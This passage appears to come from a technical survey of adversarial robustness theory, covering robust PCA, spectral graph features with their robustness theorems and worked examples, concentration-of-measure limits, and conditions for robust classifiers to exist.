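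Stable features therefore require a gap between the variance along the chosen directions and the variance along the next one. Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations*, include this gap in their analysis. They assume that the original points come from a Gaussian distribution and that the adversary sees all of them before moving each coordinate by at most ε. For one direction, with the largest variance s₁² and the second-largest s₂², the squared error of their estimate is at most proportional to

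εK · s₁/(s₁² − s₂²)

plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. More data cannot remove the first term. For every such distribution, over a broad range of budgets, they construct a second one with a different principal direction and show that the adversary can make data from one look like data from the other. The bound is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. The eigenvector feature of Garg and colleagues depends on a similar gap, between eigenvalues of a graph.

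Estimating a mean, a simpler problem in the same paper, shows why no algorithm can do better. If the adversary adds ε to every coordinate of every point, the mean moves by ε√d, and nobody can distinguish the result from clean data with a different mean. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the unavoidable error is 1. If the true mean is zero outside 100 known coordinates, an algorithm can ignore the others, and the error falls to 0.1. Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan show that a similar improvement is possible without knowing the coordinates in advance.

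Li and colleagues find that the gap also matters for their adversary with a total budget. The optimal attack on a k-dimensional subspace depends only on the budget and on the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values of the data. For centred data, each singular value is √n times the standard deviation along the corresponding direction. Their result also gives an upper limit on the damage under Definition 2 with ℓ2, because an adversary who moves each of n points by at most ε uses a total of at most ε√n.

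The name "robust PCA" usually refers to a different problem. In the best-known version, which Awasthi and colleagues attribute to Candès and colleagues, a few entries of the data matrix have errors of any size, and the algorithm has to separate these from the underlying low-dimensional data. This requires principal components that spread over many coordinates, since otherwise the data would themselves look like sparse errors, whereas resisting small changes to every coordinate under ℓ∞ requires components concentrated on few coordinates.

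Later work has followed up this connection with sparsity. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) looks for a sparse direction that maximises the variance under adversarial perturbations of the data, and asks when mixed-integer programming can find and verify it. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* uses an adversary to produce sparsity. The adversary perturbs the compressed version of each point, within a limit proportional to the sum of the absolute weights that produced it. Training against this adversary therefore penalises large sums and drives many weights to zero, so the components use few of the original variables. The paper stresses that the method is not designed to withstand outliers.

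## A feature built to meet the dataset definition

Definition 2 sets a standard for F but doesn't show how to find such an F. To meet the standard, Garg and colleagues construct a feature from the distances between data points. They use spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvalues of matrices.

### From distances to feature values

The construction has one setting, a distance threshold T. The first step is to draw the neighbourhood graph G(X), which has a node for each data point and an edge between two nodes whenever their distance is at most T. The second step is to write down the graph's Laplacian L, an n × n matrix. Entry (i, i) is the number of edges at node i, entry (i, j) is −1 if nodes i and j share an edge, and all other entries are 0. For any vector v with one value per node,

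vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the edges. The sum is small when neighbouring nodes have similar values.

An eigenvector of L is a vector v that L only rescales, so Lv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length 1, λ equals the sum above. The smallest eigenvalue, λ₁, is 0, because a constant vector has no differences between neighbours. The second eigenvector, v₂, minimizes that sum among all vectors whose entries average 0 and whose squared entries add up to 1, and the minimum is λ₂. The last step sets F(X)ᵢ to the i-th entry of v₂.

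For example, if four points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and T = 1, the graph is a chain with three edges. v₂ gives the points the values 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. The squared differences along the edges add up to λ₂ ≈ 0.59. The values 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 also average 0 and have squares that add up to 1, but their squared differences add up to 3.

This F automatically has total variance 1, as the conditions on Definition 2 require. Reordering the points reorders the values in the same way, apart from a possible change of sign. v₂ keeps the values of nearby points similar, which is roughly what a robust feature has to do.

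If the graph consists of two separate pieces, λ₂ is 0 and v₂ is constant on each piece. Garg and colleagues give an example with two clusters, where points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, each cluster forms one piece. Moving every point by ε changes each distance by at most 2ε, which removes no edges within a cluster and adds none between clusters, so the feature values do not change. If the clusters are the same size, the values are 1/√n on one and −1/√n on the other.

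If the threshold T is too small, the graph splits into many disconnected pieces. If T is so large that every pair of points shares an edge, the sum of squared differences is n for every vector that meets the two conditions, so v₂ is arbitrary. A peer reviewer of Garg and colleagues' paper asked whether there is a constructive way to choose the threshold. The theory gives no general method, but it shows what makes a threshold good.

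### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let G⁻ be the graph with threshold T − 2ε and G⁺ the graph with threshold T + 2ε, both drawn for the original dataset X. Their eigenvalues are λ₂⁻, λ₃⁻ and λ₂⁺. Theorem 1 states that for every dataset X' within distance ε of X,

min(‖F(X) − F(X')‖, ‖F(X) + F(X')‖) ≤ 2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻))

The minimum on the left allows for a change of sign. The bound on the right depends only on the original dataset, so anyone can compute it without running an attack. It is small if λ₂ hardly changes between the two thresholds and λ₃⁻ is much larger than λ₂⁻. The difference between λ₃ and λ₂ is called the eigengap.

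Because every distance changes by at most 2ε, the graph of X' contains all the edges of G⁻ and no edge that is missing from G⁺. An extra edge adds a squared difference to the sum vᵀLv, so it cannot lower the sum for any v, or lower any eigenvalue. Let w be the second eigenvector for X'. The sum for w over the edges of G⁻ is at most its sum over the edges of G(X'), which is λ₂(X') and therefore at most λ₂⁺.

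The next step is to split w into a part along v₂⁻, the second eigenvector of G⁻, and a part perpendicular to it:

w = αv₂⁻ + βu, with α² + β² = 1

Here u has length 1 and is perpendicular to both v₂⁻ and the constant vector, so its sum over the edges of G⁻ is at least λ₃⁻. The sum for w is therefore at least α²λ₂⁻ + β²λ₃⁻. Since it is also at most λ₂⁺,

β² ≤ (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)

If w differed greatly from v₂⁻, its sum over the edges of G⁻ would exceed the limit set by λ₂⁺. With the sign that brings them closer, the squared distance between w and v₂⁻ is 2(1 − |α|), which is at most 2β². The same argument applies to the second eigenvector of X itself, because X is within its own budget. F(X) and F(X') are therefore both close to v₂⁻, and adding the two distances gives the factor 2√2.

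Two unit vectors are never more than √2 apart once the better sign is chosen, so Theorem 1 is informative only if the ratio of eigenvalue differences is below 1/4. The bound at the end of the proof is also looser than necessary, since 2(1 − |α|) is close to β² when β is small. In that case, a factor of about 2 could replace 2√2.

### Two clusters with one possible link

Suppose one cluster on a line has 49 points at 0 and one at 0.5, and a second cluster has one point at 1.6 and 49 at 2.1. Let T = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.8 in G⁻ and 1.2 in G⁺. In both graphs, every two points in the same cluster share an edge. The points at 0.5 and 1.6 are 1.1 apart, so they share an edge in G⁺ but not in G⁻ or G(X). Every other pair from different clusters is at least 1.6 apart.

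The three eigenvalues are easy to find or bound:

- λ₂⁻ = 0, because G⁻ has two separate pieces.
- λ₃⁻ = 50, because the nonzero eigenvalues of a fully connected group of 50 nodes all equal 50.
- λ₂⁺ ≤ 0.04. If one cluster has the value 0.1 and the other −0.1, only the link contributes to the sum, and it contributes 0.2². The minimum cannot be higher.

The original feature values are 0.1 and −0.1, and the bound is 2√2 · √(0.04/50) = 0.08. By the rule from the previous section, 99% of values change by at most 10 × 0.08/√100 = 0.08, nearly as large as the values themselves. 75% change by at most 2 × 0.08/√100 = 0.016, about a sixth of the typical value. With only 100 points, the limit of 0.08 holds for every point, so no attack can move a point's value across zero into the other cluster's range.

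The adversary can create the link by moving the points at 0.5 and 1.6 to 0.55 and 1.55, but it cannot change any other edge. Solving the eigenvector equation for the linked graph gives λ₂ ≈ 0.038. The values of the two linked points shrink in magnitude from 0.1 to 0.096, and the other 98 values hardly change. The total change is about 0.0054, so the bound is about 15 times too large here. The reviewers also complained that the bounds appear very loose.

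The bound grows as more links between the clusters become possible. If G⁺ has e such links, λ₂⁺ is at most 0.04e and the bound is 0.08√e.

| Possible links, out of 2,500 pairs | Bound on the total change | Limit for 75% of values | Share that can change by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.016 | none |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.08 | less than 16% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.16 | less than 64% |
| 313 or more | over √2 | no information | no information |

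### Signs, outliers and several features

If v₂ is an eigenvector, so is −v₂, and the construction does not specify which to use. F therefore satisfies Definition 2 only up to sign. Garg and colleagues consider this harmless because a linear classifier that fits F(X) can fit −F(X) equally well with its weights reversed. That holds if the sign also changes for the training data and the classifier is trained afterwards. A classifier with fixed weights could mislabel every point if the sign flipped.

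A small eigengap is more serious. If we add one point at 100 to the two clusters above, G(X) has three pieces, so λ₂ and λ₃ are both 0 and v₂ is not unique. It may separate the two clusters, separate the outlier from everything else, or do some of each. If the adversary then creates the link between the clusters, only two pieces remain and v₂ must separate the outlier from the rest. The feature can change by as much as √2 even though the adversary has altered only one edge. The denominator λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻ in Theorem 1 is 0, so the theorem gives no bound. *Towards Stable, Globally Expressive Graph Representations with Laplacian Eigenvectors* (2024) describes the same weakness in neural networks that process graphs. Their output is unstable if they treat eigenvectors with different eigenvalues separately, because a slight change in the graph can alter which eigenvectors share an eigenvalue.

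Using several eigenvectors together can solve the problem. Garg and colleagues give each point k values, its entries in v₂ to v₍ₖ₊₁₎. Theorem 2 then bounds the change up to an invertible linear transformation M, which plays the part that the sign plays for one feature:

√(Σᵢ ‖M F(X)ᵢ − F(X')ᵢ‖²) ≤ 2√(2k) · √((λ₍ₖ₊₁₎⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₍ₖ₊₂₎⁻ − λ₂⁻))

The proof follows that of Theorem 1, but uses the space spanned by the k eigenvectors instead of a single eigenvector. In the example with the outlier, k = 2 is enough, because any two suitable eigenvectors together describe the same three groups. Since λ₃⁺ is at most 0.04 and λ₄⁻ is 50, the bound is 0.11, compared with a total size of √2 for the two features. A linear classifier can compensate for the transformation M by adjusting its weights, again provided that its training data undergo the same transformation.

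### A value for a new point

Definition 1 requires a function that gives a value to any single input. Garg and colleagues obtain one by fixing a training set X of n points as a reference. To compute f(x), they add x to the dataset, build the neighbourhood graph of all n + 1 points and take x's entry in the second eigenvector. They choose whichever of the eigenvector's two possible signs gives the training points' entries the larger inner product with v₂(X).

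The adversary can now move only x, so each distance between x and a training point changes by at most ε and the other distances stay the same. The graphs for the bound accordingly use the thresholds T − ε and T + ε for edges at x and T for all others. With the eigenvalues of these graphs, Theorem 3 uses the quantity

δₓ = 6√2 · √((λ₂⁺(x) − λ₂⁻(x))/(λ₃⁻(x) − λ₂⁻(x)))

If the eigengap satisfies a certain condition, then with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of X, at most 5% of inputs x have a perturbation within the budget that changes f by δₓ or more.

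The factor is three times that of Theorem 1 because the sign rule does not always choose the sign that brings the two eigenvectors closer. If the eigenvector for x is less than 45° from the reference, the rule guarantees only that the eigenvector for the perturbed point x' is at most 90° from the reference. The two eigenvectors may then be up to 135° apart. At that angle their distance is 1.85, and flipping one of them would reduce it to 0.77. The distance is therefore never more than three times what the better sign would give.

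Definition 1 requires a single δ, but δₓ differs from input to input. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of inputs have a δₓ at least 20 times the average. Together with the 5% that Theorem 3 already excludes, this leaves out at most 10% of inputs, so f is (ε, 20E[δₓ], 0.1) robust. One training set in 20 may still produce an f without this guarantee.

The eigengap condition requires the average of 1/(λ₃(X) − λ₂(X)) over training sets to be at most "some small enough constant c". The constants in the proof require c to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a typical eigengap must be at least about 200,000. No eigenvalue of this Laplacian exceeds n, the number of training points, so the theorem as proved needs more than 200,000 points. Two equal, fully connected clusters need about 400,000, because λ₃ is then n/2. Most of this requirement comes from a crude step in the proof that allows λ₂(X) to be as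 large as n. If the training graph always consists of two disconnected pieces, λ₂(X) is 0, and the same proof works for 10,000 points with an eigengap of about 250.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may be weak for a single value. Theorem 3 bounds the change in one entry by the change in the whole vector, which has length 1, while a typical entry is only about 1/√n. For example, if the training data form two fully connected clusters of 5,000 points each, and a new point x belongs to the first and can gain one link to the second, then λ₂⁺(x) is about 0.0004 and λ₃⁻(x) is 5,000. The bound δₓ is then about 0.0024, a quarter of the typical value of 0.01, although f(x) changes by only about 0.000004.

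Applying Markov's inequality can remove even this margin. If every input could gain such a link, 20E[δₓ] would be 0.048, nearly five times the typical value. If only one input in 100 could gain one and the others could not change any edge between the clusters, 20E[δₓ] would be 0.0005, which is informative. Someone who can compute δₓ for a sample of inputs can do better by estimating how often δₓ exceeds a chosen tolerance directly, without Markov's inequality.

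Some inputs must be vulnerable, at least for a small enough tolerance, unless D avoids certain regions. This is because f(x) depends only on which training points are within distance T of x, so f is a step function and the earlier argument about classifiers on a connected domain applies to it.

A practical drawback is that each new input requires computing n distances and a new eigenvector. For this reason, Awasthi and colleagues, who call this work the closest to their own on robust PCA, find it unclear how to use the features efficiently on new points.

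### Two concentric spheres

Garg and colleagues prove much more for one artificial dataset. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) draws points with equal probability from two spheres around the origin in d dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and labels each point by its sphere. The dataset is a hard test because, as Zhao explains, in high dimensions even a small set of misclassified points can lie close to a large share of all points. It was also very hard to train standard networks to be robust on this dataset.

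The spectral method uses a different effect of high dimension. Two random points on spheres of radius r₁ and r₂ are almost always about √(r₁² + r₂²) apart. This distance is 1.41 for two inner points, 1.64 for an inner and an outer point, and 1.84 for two outer points. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points. In a neighbourhood graph with a threshold between 1.41 and 1.64, all the inner points share edges and every outer point is isolated.

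For an outer radius R, Theorem 5 uses ε = (R − 1)/8 and T = √2 + 2ε. For R = 1.3, these are 0.0375 and 1.49. With N training points on each sphere, the graph has N + 1 pieces, so the method uses N + 1 eigenvectors. A new inner point joins the large piece and a new outer point stays isolated, and a perturbation of size ε changes neither outcome. The map therefore gives all inner points one feature vector and all outer points another, except for a share γ that shrinks exponentially as d grows. Under the reading of ties explained earlier, the map is (ε, 0, γ) robust, and almost any classifier trained on these features will be nearly perfect even under attack.

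The proof has a small gap for outer points. An isolated new point brings the number of pieces to N + 2, so the N + 1 lowest eigenvectors are no longer unique. Using all eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 closes the gap. Outer points then receive the zero vector, and inner points a vector of length √N/(N + 1).

The result applies with these settings only if the dimension is very high. The proof requires all distances between a new inner point and the inner training points to be at most √2 + ε, or 1.45. In 10,000 dimensions with 1,000 inner training points, about 0.004% of new inner points fail this condition. In 500 dimensions, about 11% of the distances are too long, so almost every new inner point fails it.

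A much simpler classifier, which labels a point by whether its length exceeds 1.15, is more robust. It withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.15, four times the budget in the theorem. But choosing that rule requires knowing that length separates the two groups, whereas the spectral method finds them from distances alone. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) analyses another general method on the same spheres. That method also withstands only smaller perturbations than the best possible classifier does.

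### Handwritten digits

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the features help classify real images under attack. They built one graph from 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images of handwritten digits, using ℓ2 distance and T = 9. Because some images had far more neighbours than others, they used the scaled Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square roots of the two nodes' edge counts. Each image got 20 values, one from each of the eigenvectors for λ₂ to λ₂₁, and they trained a linear classifier to predict the digit from these values.

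A second version replaced the threshold with weighted edges between every pair of images. Each edge had weight exp(−0.1·dist²), which is 0.08 at distance 5 and 0.0003 at distance 9. A small perturbation then changes the weights slightly instead of adding or deleting whole edges. The comparison model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on adversarial examples.

The classifier with weighted edges was more accurate than the network on large enough perturbations. It also did better than the version with a threshold, probably because the threshold discards most of the information in the distances.

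This comparison favours the spectral features, because the adversarial images were computed from the neural network's own gradients and then reused against the spectral classifiers. Garg and colleagues used such transfer attacks because they often succeed, but a failed one shows only that those particular perturbations do not work. An attacker who knew about the graph would instead move an image towards images of another digit, to change its neighbours. Garg and colleagues did not try a direct attack, because computing gradients through the eigenvectors of such a large matrix takes a very large amount of computation. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the accuracy and present the test as a proof of concept.

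The theorems do not fill this gap, because they concern the ordinary Laplacian with a threshold. Another reviewer asked why robust features should lead to a robust classifier. The earlier argument that stable features lead to stable scores depends on the size of the classifier's weights. With 10,000 points, the feature may be near 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. Separating their scores by 2 then takes a weight of 100, which turns a shift of 0.005 in the feature into a shift of 0.5 in the score. A robust feature helps only if its δ is small compared with the differences in feature values that the classifier relies on.

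### Later spectral methods

Later work has used neighbourhood graphs to study robustness, though mostly without building on this feature. *Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs* (Thorpe and Wang, 2021) gives the closest guarantee. Its method assumes that some points of the dataset have known labels and fixes the values at these points to the labels. It chooses the other values to minimise the same sum of squared differences, with a weight for each edge. Because the labels are fixed, the sign is no longer arbitrary.

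Thorpe and Wang let the adversary move every point by up to ε in ℓ2, as in Definition 2, but not change the labels. Let β be the share of labelled points and T the length scale of the graph. They prove that if ε is at most c√β·T, then with high probability no value away from the edge of the data region changes by more than

δ = C · (T/√β) · log(√β/T)

where c and C are constants. This limit applies to each point separately. Quadrupling the share of labelled points doubles the permitted budget. The proof does not involve an eigengap. It shows that the perturbed points still resemble independent draws from D, so that known results for large samples apply both before and after the attack. In both cases the values are close to the true labels, and therefore close to each other. This requires the labels to vary smoothly and the density of D to stay above some positive level throughout the region.

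The theorem leaves c and C unspecified, so Thorpe and Wang estimated them from part of the data. For telling the digits 1 and 7 apart with 1,000 labelled images, this gave a budget of 0.703. Accuracy was 98.9% without an attack and between 98.7% and 98.9% under five attacks. One attack moves each image directly towards the nearest training image with the other label (the printed formula has the opposite sign). The other four transfer perturbations from stand-in models. The attack sizes were spread between 0 and 0.703, so these figures do not show accuracy under the strongest attacks alone. The test is better than one based on transfer alone, but it also lacks an attack optimised against the graph classifier itself.

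Other methods use Laplacians to measure the robustness of an existing model. *SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) draws one graph that connects each input to its nearest neighbours and another that does the same for the model's outputs. The SPADE score is the largest possible ratio of vᵀLv on the input graph to vᵀLv on the output graph. It is high if the model sends neighbouring inputs to distant outputs. For example, if six edges connect a group of points to the rest in the input graph but only one does in the output graph, the score is at least 6.

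The score fell from 42 to 33 for digit classifiers trained against increasingly large perturbations, and from 432 to 79 for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Computing the score requires only the model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients. However, the score compares data points with one another, so it can miss an adversarial image that lies close to one data point and far from all others. *SAGMAN* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to neural networks that process graphs. It first represents each node by its entries in the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, which works best if the graph has a large eigengap, a property Theorem 1 also requires. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) uses robustness scores to prune the graphs given to such networks.

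Research on kernels supports the idea that smooth eigenvectors give robust features. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as the weight exp(−0.1·dist²) in the digit test. The smallest eigenvalues of the scaled Laplacian correspond to the largest eigenvalues of the scaled weight matrix. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) studies the kernel that describes how very wide neural networks learn. Features from this kernel's top eigenvectors tend to be robust, while many others predict the label but are easy to perturb. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) then proved that features from the top eigenvectors are more robust.

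## What the data allow any robust function to achieve

Theorem 1 bounds how far the eigenvector feature can move under attack. If that bound is large, another feature might be more robust. Theorem 4 of Garg and colleagues limits how robust any feature of a dataset can be.

### Swapping neighbours

Let F be any feature that is (ε, δ) robust for X and meets the two conditions against trivial answers (total variance 1 and no dependence on the order of the points). Draw the neighbourhood graph with threshold ε, so that an edge joins two points whenever the adversary can move one onto the other. Let λ₂ be the second eigenvalue of its Laplacian, and let d be the largest number of edges at any node. (Only in this argument does d not mean the dimension.)

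A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. The adversary can pick any matching and swap the two points at the ends of each edge, because no point then moves by more than ε. The new dataset contains the same points in a different order, so F has to swap their values too. If v = F(X), robustness therefore implies that for every matching M,

Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² ≤ δ²

where the sum runs over the edges in M. Vizing's theorem, a standard result about graphs, guarantees that at most d + 1 matchings are enough to cover all the edges without overlap. Adding up their sums gives at most (d + 1)δ². The total is also vᵀLv, which is at least λ₂ for any vector with total variance 1. It follows that

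λ₂ ≤ (d + 1)δ²  and  δ ≥ √(λ₂/(d + 1))

The right-hand side depends only on the distances between the data points. In the proof, each swap changes two values. Counting both raises the limit by a factor of √2, but the figures below use the published version.

Suppose that all n points lie within ε of each other. Every pair then shares an edge, so λ₂ = n, d = n − 1, and the limit is δ ≥ 1, at which Definition 2 guarantees almost nothing. The adversary can put the points in any order, so no feature can reliably tell them apart. The limit assumes that the feature's overall sign is fixed. With two points and the values 0.71 and −0.71, a swap only reverses the sign, which the eigenvector feature's robustness "up to sign" permits.

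Suppose 100 points are evenly spaced on a ring, each within ε of only its two neighbours. Then λ₂ = 2 − 2cos(2π/100) ≈ 0.0039 and d = 2, so δ is at least 0.036. A better attack moves every point one place round the ring, which changes any feature by at least √λ₂ ≈ 0.063. If that change is spread evenly, the feature's value at each point changes by 0.0063, compared with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the points. These limits therefore allow a fairly robust feature on the ring.

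The limit remains if points are added and ε stays the same. With 10,000 points on the same ring, each has 100 neighbours on either side, and δ is still at least 0.026. A single isolated point removes the limit, because λ₂ is then 0. This fits the earlier example of the outlier feature, which is perfectly robust.

The limit also applies to classifiers, which was one of the reasons for studying features without labels. Suppose a classifier gives each of two labels to half the points. Scaled to total variance 1, its values are 1/√n and −1/√n, so its value at each vulnerable point can change by 2/√n. If a share γ of the points is vulnerable, the smallest valid δ satisfies δ² = 4γ, so by the limit γ is at least λ₂/(4(d + 1)). When all points lie within ε of each other, this lower bound is 25%, although the true share is 100%.

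### Why the limit needs so much data

Garg and colleagues concede that a meaningful limit would often require an extremely large dataset, and consider the result mainly of theoretical interest. The adversary in their proof only moves data points onto other data points. Two different photographs are almost never within 8/255 of each other in every pixel value, so at that budget the graph has hardly any edges and the limit is δ ≥ 0. If the data fill a region of 20 dimensions, halving ε requires about a million times as many points for each point to keep the same number of neighbours. A real adversary can also move a photograph to positions that no data point occupies, which the proof does not cover.

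In full, Theorem 4 compares the eigenvector feature with the best possible one. If any feature is (ε, δ) robust for X, the eigenvector feature with threshold 2ε/3 is (ε/6, δ') robust up to sign, with

δ' = δ · √(8(d + 1)/(λ₃ − λ₂))

Here d still comes from the graph with threshold ε, but λ₂ and λ₃ come from the graph with threshold ε/3. This follows from Theorem 1, because a budget of ε/6 changes each distance by at most ε/3, so the theorem's two thresholds become ε/3 and ε. The theorem's numerator is then at most the λ₂ of the graph with threshold ε, which is at most (d + 1)δ² by the matching argument.

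For two tight clusters of equal size with few possible links between them, d + 1 and the eigengap are both about n/2, so δ' is about 2.8δ. The eigenvector feature is then nearly as robust as any feature can be, though only against an adversary with a sixth of the budget. On the ring, λ₂ and λ₃ are equal by symmetry, so the comparison gives no information.

### Forty-five pairs of digits

Garg and colleagues also looked for a link between eigenvalues and robustness in real data. They made 45 datasets from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, one for each pair of digits, with 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images each. On each dataset they trained a small neural network on adversarial examples and measured its error under ℓ2 perturbations of size 1. They computed the ratio of eigenvalues from Theorem 1 for the same images. The lower threshold was the smallest at which every image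 had a neighbour, and the upper threshold was 2 higher.

After removing one outlier, they found a correlation of 0.52 between the bound and the error under attack, which they call "not too strong". If the other 44 datasets were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.26 to 0.71, but each digit appears in nine of the pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The experiment supports a link between the geometry of a dataset and the robustness that one training method achieves on it. It does not test Theorem 4, because the computed quantity is the upper bound for the eigenvector feature. It also departs from Theorem 1 by using the scaled Laplacian and thresholds that correspond to a budget of 0.5 instead of 1. The link may have a simpler explanation, since similar digits are harder to tell apart even without an attack, and the error under attack includes those mistakes.

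### Bit strings and the spread of errors

Stronger limits can be proved if the distribution is known exactly. Diochnos and colleagues consider strings of n bits, all equally likely, and an adversary who flips bits to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong (the error-region test). Their limit applies to every classifier with some ordinary error, whatever the true labelling.

Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of all strings of 10,000 bits. The adversary's success depends on how many other strings lie near that 1%. According to a theorem attributed to Harper and Nigmatullin, Hamming balls, such as all strings with at most a given number of ones, have the fewest nearby strings among sets of a given size. The number of ones has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so the 1% of strings with the fewest ones have fewer than about 4,884. By flipping at most 117 bits, the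 adversary can turn any string with up to 5,000 ones, which is about half of all strings, into one of these. The adversary does at least as well if the errors form any other set of the same size.

For large n, raising the error from μ to μ' takes about √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2 flips.

| Bits | Flips from 1% error to 50% | Share of the bits | Flips from 1% error to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% | 74 |
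| 10,000 | 117 | 1.2% | 234 |
| 100,000 | 370 | 0.37% | 740 |

These figures correspond to 1.17√n and 2.34√n. Diochnos and colleagues also prove slightly weaker bounds, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, that hold for every n. Better training helps little, since 238 flips out of 10,000 still raise the error to 50% when the classifier is wrong on only one string in a million. Only a classifier that is never wrong avoids the limit. Flipping 117 randomly chosen bits, by contrast, leaves the error at exactly 1%, because a uniformly random string is still uniformly random after the flips.

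The same geometry limits functions that have no correct output, the case Definition 1 covers. For any function that returns 1 on half the strings of 10,000 bits and 0 on the other half, an adversary with 117 flips can reach a string with output 1 from all but about 1% of strings. The same is true for output 0, so at least 98% of inputs are vulnerable. A majority vote of the bits is about as robust as such a function can be.

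*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every distribution with concentration of measure, which means that nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that holds half of it. Expanding an error region until it holds half the probability, and then expanding it again, covers nearly all of it. The property holds for uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and for strings with independent entries, whatever the distribution of each entry. In these cases the adversary needs a distance of order √n, while a typical input has a size of order n. Under the standard Gaussian, which also has the property, a move of 2.33 in ℓ2 is enough to raise the error from 1% to 50% in any dimension, although typical inputs get longer as the dimension grows.

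Independent training examples also form such a string. Mahloujifar and colleagues deduce that an adversary who sees all m training examples can replace roughly √m of them with other correctly labelled examples and make a deterministic learning algorithm almost certain to fail on a chosen test input. This works if the algorithm had even a small chance, such as 1/m, of failing on that input before the attack.

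Neither result covers photographs or recorded speech. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and most random combinations of pixel values look like noise. Diochnos and colleagues state this limitation and describe their bounds as first steps.

### Data in small, separate regions

People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so a robust classifier of photographs evidently exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They scale all inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 and use the corrupted-instance test.

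They first prove a necessary condition. If some classifier has a risk of at most γ against an ℓ2 budget of ε, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − γ of its probability in a region of volume at most

C · exp(−dε)

where d is again the dimension and C is the volume of all inputs to which the classifier gives that label. The reason is that robustly classified inputs must lie at least ε inside this larger region. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume, by a result called the Brunn–Minkowski theorem.

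A CIFAR-10 image has a length of at most about 55, so a budget of 0.5 becomes 0.009 after scaling. The robustly classified images of one class then occupy at most about a trillionth of that class's region. This limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

The sufficient condition of Pal and colleagues requires separation as well as small volume, because two classes could occupy the same small region. If each class has at least 1 − a of its probability in its own region, and at most b within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then some classifier has a risk of at most a + b. The construction removes from each region all points within 2ε of another region. The ε-balls around the remaining points of different classes cannot overlap, so the classifier can label every point in them correctly.

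For example, suppose each of two classes fills a very thin slab inside a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, with one slab around x₁ = 0 and the other around x₂ = 0. The slabs cross, but few points lie near the crossing. With ε = 0.01, some classifier has a risk of at most about 2%, in any number of dimensions.

These results do not contradict the limits for bit strings, because the two use "concentration" in different senses. Concentration of measure means that no two sets of inputs with substantial probability are far apart, whereas Pal and colleagues mean that the data occupy little volume. If the data form two small clusters far from each other, each with half the probability, they are concentrated in Pal and colleagues' sense but lack concentration of measure.

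Uniform bit strings are the opposite case. With 10,000 bits and a budget of 117 flips, the sufficient condition requires two regions more than 234 flips apart. By the theorem about Hamming balls, two such regions cannot each contain more than about 1% of all strings. The condition fails wherever the limit is a meaningful restriction.

Pal and colleagues make the same point with an example on a sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with its distance from P uniform between 0 and 0.1, and the other covers the rest of the sphere evenly. An earlier limit for spheres includes the highest density of a class as a factor, but this density is infinite at P, so the limit gives no useful bound here. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes, and perturbations of up to 0.01 make only 10% of the first class vulnerable. In high dimensions almost none of the second class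 is vulnerable, so about 5% of the data is vulnerable overall if the classes are equally common.

The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for finding one. It is also unknown whether photographs meet the sufficient condition. Pal and colleagues cite human vision and the classifiers with certificates as evidence, but infer only that photographs may be concentrated.

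### A condition that is both necessary and sufficient

The two conditions of Pal and colleagues leave a gap between them. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, closes it for a given classifier and a finite dataset. The classifier has a risk of at most γ exactly when someone can choose a subset of the points in each class such that

- the chosen points make up at least a share 1 − γ of the dataset, and
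- the classifier gives the correct label to every input within ε of a chosen point.

If seven points out of ten pass the second test, the classifier's risk is exactly 30%. The condition is exact because it nearly restates the definition, with the set of all robustly classified points as the best choice. It replaces the volume condition, which is vacuous for a finite dataset because finitely many points have no volume. Chu notes that finding the subsets is NP-hard, so the condition does not make robustness easier to check.

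Some classifier can therefore achieve a risk of at most γ on the dataset if and only if we can delete at most a share γ of the points so that no ε-balls around differently labelled points overlap. With two classes, standard matching algorithms quickly find the smallest number of deletions. But the resulting classifier may classify poorly away from the data it was built on, so a low risk on the dataset does not imply a low risk on new inputs.

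### How many examples robust learning needs

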